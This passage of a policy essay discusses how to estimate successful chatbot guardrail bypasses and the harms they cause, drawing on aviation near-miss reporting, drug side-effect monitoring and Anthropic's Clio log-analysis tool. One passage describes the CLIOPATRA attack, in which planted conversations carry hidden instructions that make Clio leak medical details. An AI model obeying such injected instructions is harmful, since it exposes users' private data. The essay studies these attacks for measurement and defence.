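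The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union said the regulator could not be the one receiving the information. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running a new system the following year.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes identifying details and destroys the original. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.

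People who file reports also get some protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was accidental, the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, and the FAA's *Business Rules* require NASA to forward reports of them to the authorities.

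NASA had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023. Sidhu and colleagues write that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Staff at AI companies could use one to report, for example, that a filter had been off for a weekend, or that managers had decided not to refer a series of violent users to the police. Analysts who saw reports from several companies might notice that the same pretext was working on all of the companies' chatbots. An immediate threat to life would still have to go to the police.

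The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots report their own honest mistakes, while a fraudster has no reason to report his own jailbreak. Reports of jailbreaks would come from staff and researchers, who usually see the chat but not what the user did next.

Voluntary reports also can't give a rate by themselves. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is poor evidence that flying had become safer.

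Several proposals would adapt this model to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events and cites NASA's system as an example of confidential reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to improve the European Union's AI incident rules by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) evaluates AI incident reporting partly on whether it covers near misses. MITRE is developing a confidential repository, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

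### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators face a problem more like that of estimating chatbot harm, because millions of people use the products and only some of the harm is noticed. Doctors, patients and relatives can report a suspected side effect to the manufacturer or the authorities. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of side effects.

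Even severe drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The invented detection probabilities of 5% and 50% are therefore both realistic, at least for medicines. Chatbot harms may be harder to detect, because a doctor who sees a rash has reason to ask which drugs the patient takes, but has no similar reason to ask about chats.

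Detection also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that reporting can depend on how new a drug is and how much media attention it gets. Reports of chatbot harm may similarly rise after a well-known lawsuit, even if harm has not increased.

The same analysis compared 20,854 German reports with the number of prescriptions, which is the kind of denominator that chatbots lack. Prescription data leave out drugs that people buy without a prescription or receive in hospital. Open-weight models create a similar gap because nobody logs their use.

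Drug researchers can measure under-reporting directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. If the voluntary system recorded two reactions per 10,000 doses and the active study found 20, the detection probability would be 10%. An equivalent for chatbots would compare the harm recorded in a database with the harm investigators find when they actively look for it.

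### Analysing chat logs without reading them

Companies can estimate B, the number of successful bypasses, from their logs, but having staff read millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to avoid this. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that involve too few people. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the descriptions that remain.

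Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial test conversations into the right category. Tamkin and colleagues also used it to find gaps in Anthropic's automated safety checks. The checks flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an extremely violent and sexual novel, and 31% in a group about role-play without limits. If the checks flagged 31% of successful bypasses, the true number would be more than three times the company's count. But a conversation the checks missed isn't necessarily a bypass, because the model may have refused.

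Clio was designed to find patterns across many conversations, not a single catastrophic misuse. It also has no data on what users do afterwards and can't reliably distinguish a pretext from an honest explanation. Anthropic turns off some privacy protections when it uses Clio to find abusers, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

Some conversations leave no log to analyse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes business customers whose data Anthropic does not keep. It acknowledges that theft of customers' login details is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and describes a plan to store such data in cloud systems that the customers control. Under that plan, a national count of bypasses would require the cooperation of those customers as well as the AI companies.

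In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and the groups analysed the results. A similar study could estimate how often Claude refuses a dangerous request and then complies after the user rewords it.

### Starting from the harm

Even perfect chat logs would not show what happened after the chat ended. At a rate of 40 harms per million bypasses, investigators following up a random sample would have to trace about 25,000 bypasses to find one that led to harm. It makes more sense to start with people who have been harmed and look for any related chats.

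Suppose investigators take a random sample of 500 deaths from suicide or overdose and, with the families' consent, read the chats on each person's phone. If ten of the 500 people had bypassed a guardrail to get relevant advice, the rate would be 2%. In a country with 5,000 such deaths a year, that implies about 100 cases, with a range of roughly 55 to 180 from sampling error. Investigators would not have to estimate d, because they would have checked the chats for every sampled death instead of relying on reported cases.

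Locked phones and families who refuse to take part could bias the result. And the study would show only that a bypass came before the death, not that the person would have lived without it.

Police could sample attacks and frauds in the same way if officers recorded chatbot use in a fixed field instead of somewhere in a long case file. The field would need separate answers for "no" and "not checked". Otherwise, a force that never looked at anyone's chats would appear to have no cases.

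### Privacy, secrecy, liability and cost

The privacy objection is serious because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, crimes and marriages, and even summaries of those conversations can leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They inserted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's, with hidden instructions to reveal private details. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted.

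Anthropic reported that testers who audited the privacy of its pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who know a study's design and plant conversations to exploit it. Annamalai's team did not attack the live system, where an attacker might have to insert a very large number of conversations, so the 65% figure is not an estimate of the risk to Claude's users.

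*Urania* (2025) describes a safer design based on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost as likely if any one user's data were missing. A common way to achieve this is to add random noise to each count. Noise of about ten hardly matters in a count of one million bypasses, but it makes a count of five deaths useless. Differential privacy therefore suits the count of bypasses, which is the denominator of the harm rate. Investigators can establish the harms from case files, with consent or a court order.

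A public database might also teach attackers what works, but it could leave out the prompts, because a label such as "pretext" is enough for a count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests using broad categories instead of narrative text and giving more detail only to courts and people who need to reproduce the problem. Even a broad category could reveal that a particular version was easy to fool, so publication should wait until the company has fixed the weakness. Keeping everything secret wouldn't protect much, since most of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs succeeded with simple false claims. Longpre and colleagues add that confusing reporting channels contribute to a culture in which people post jailbreaks on social media.

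Companies have reason to fear that a frank report will be used against them in court. The FAA received few reports in 1975, which suggests that a reporting system that ignores this fear would receive few too. European aviation law requires reports but treats them non-punitively and removes names, so a reporting requirement doesn't have to depend on punishment. But protecting reports should not deprive victims of evidence. A law could bar plaintiffs from using a company's near-miss report while still letting them demand the original chat log. It could also exclude deaths and serious injuries from the protection, much as NASA's system excludes accidents.

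Cost is the weakest objection to counting bypasses. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. Human review is more expensive, but NASA keeps it manageable by entering fewer than 20% of reports in its database after the first screening. Investigating 500 deaths would cost far more per case, because somebody has to approach each family, unlock the phone and read months of conversations. A study every few years might be affordable even if a permanent programme were not.
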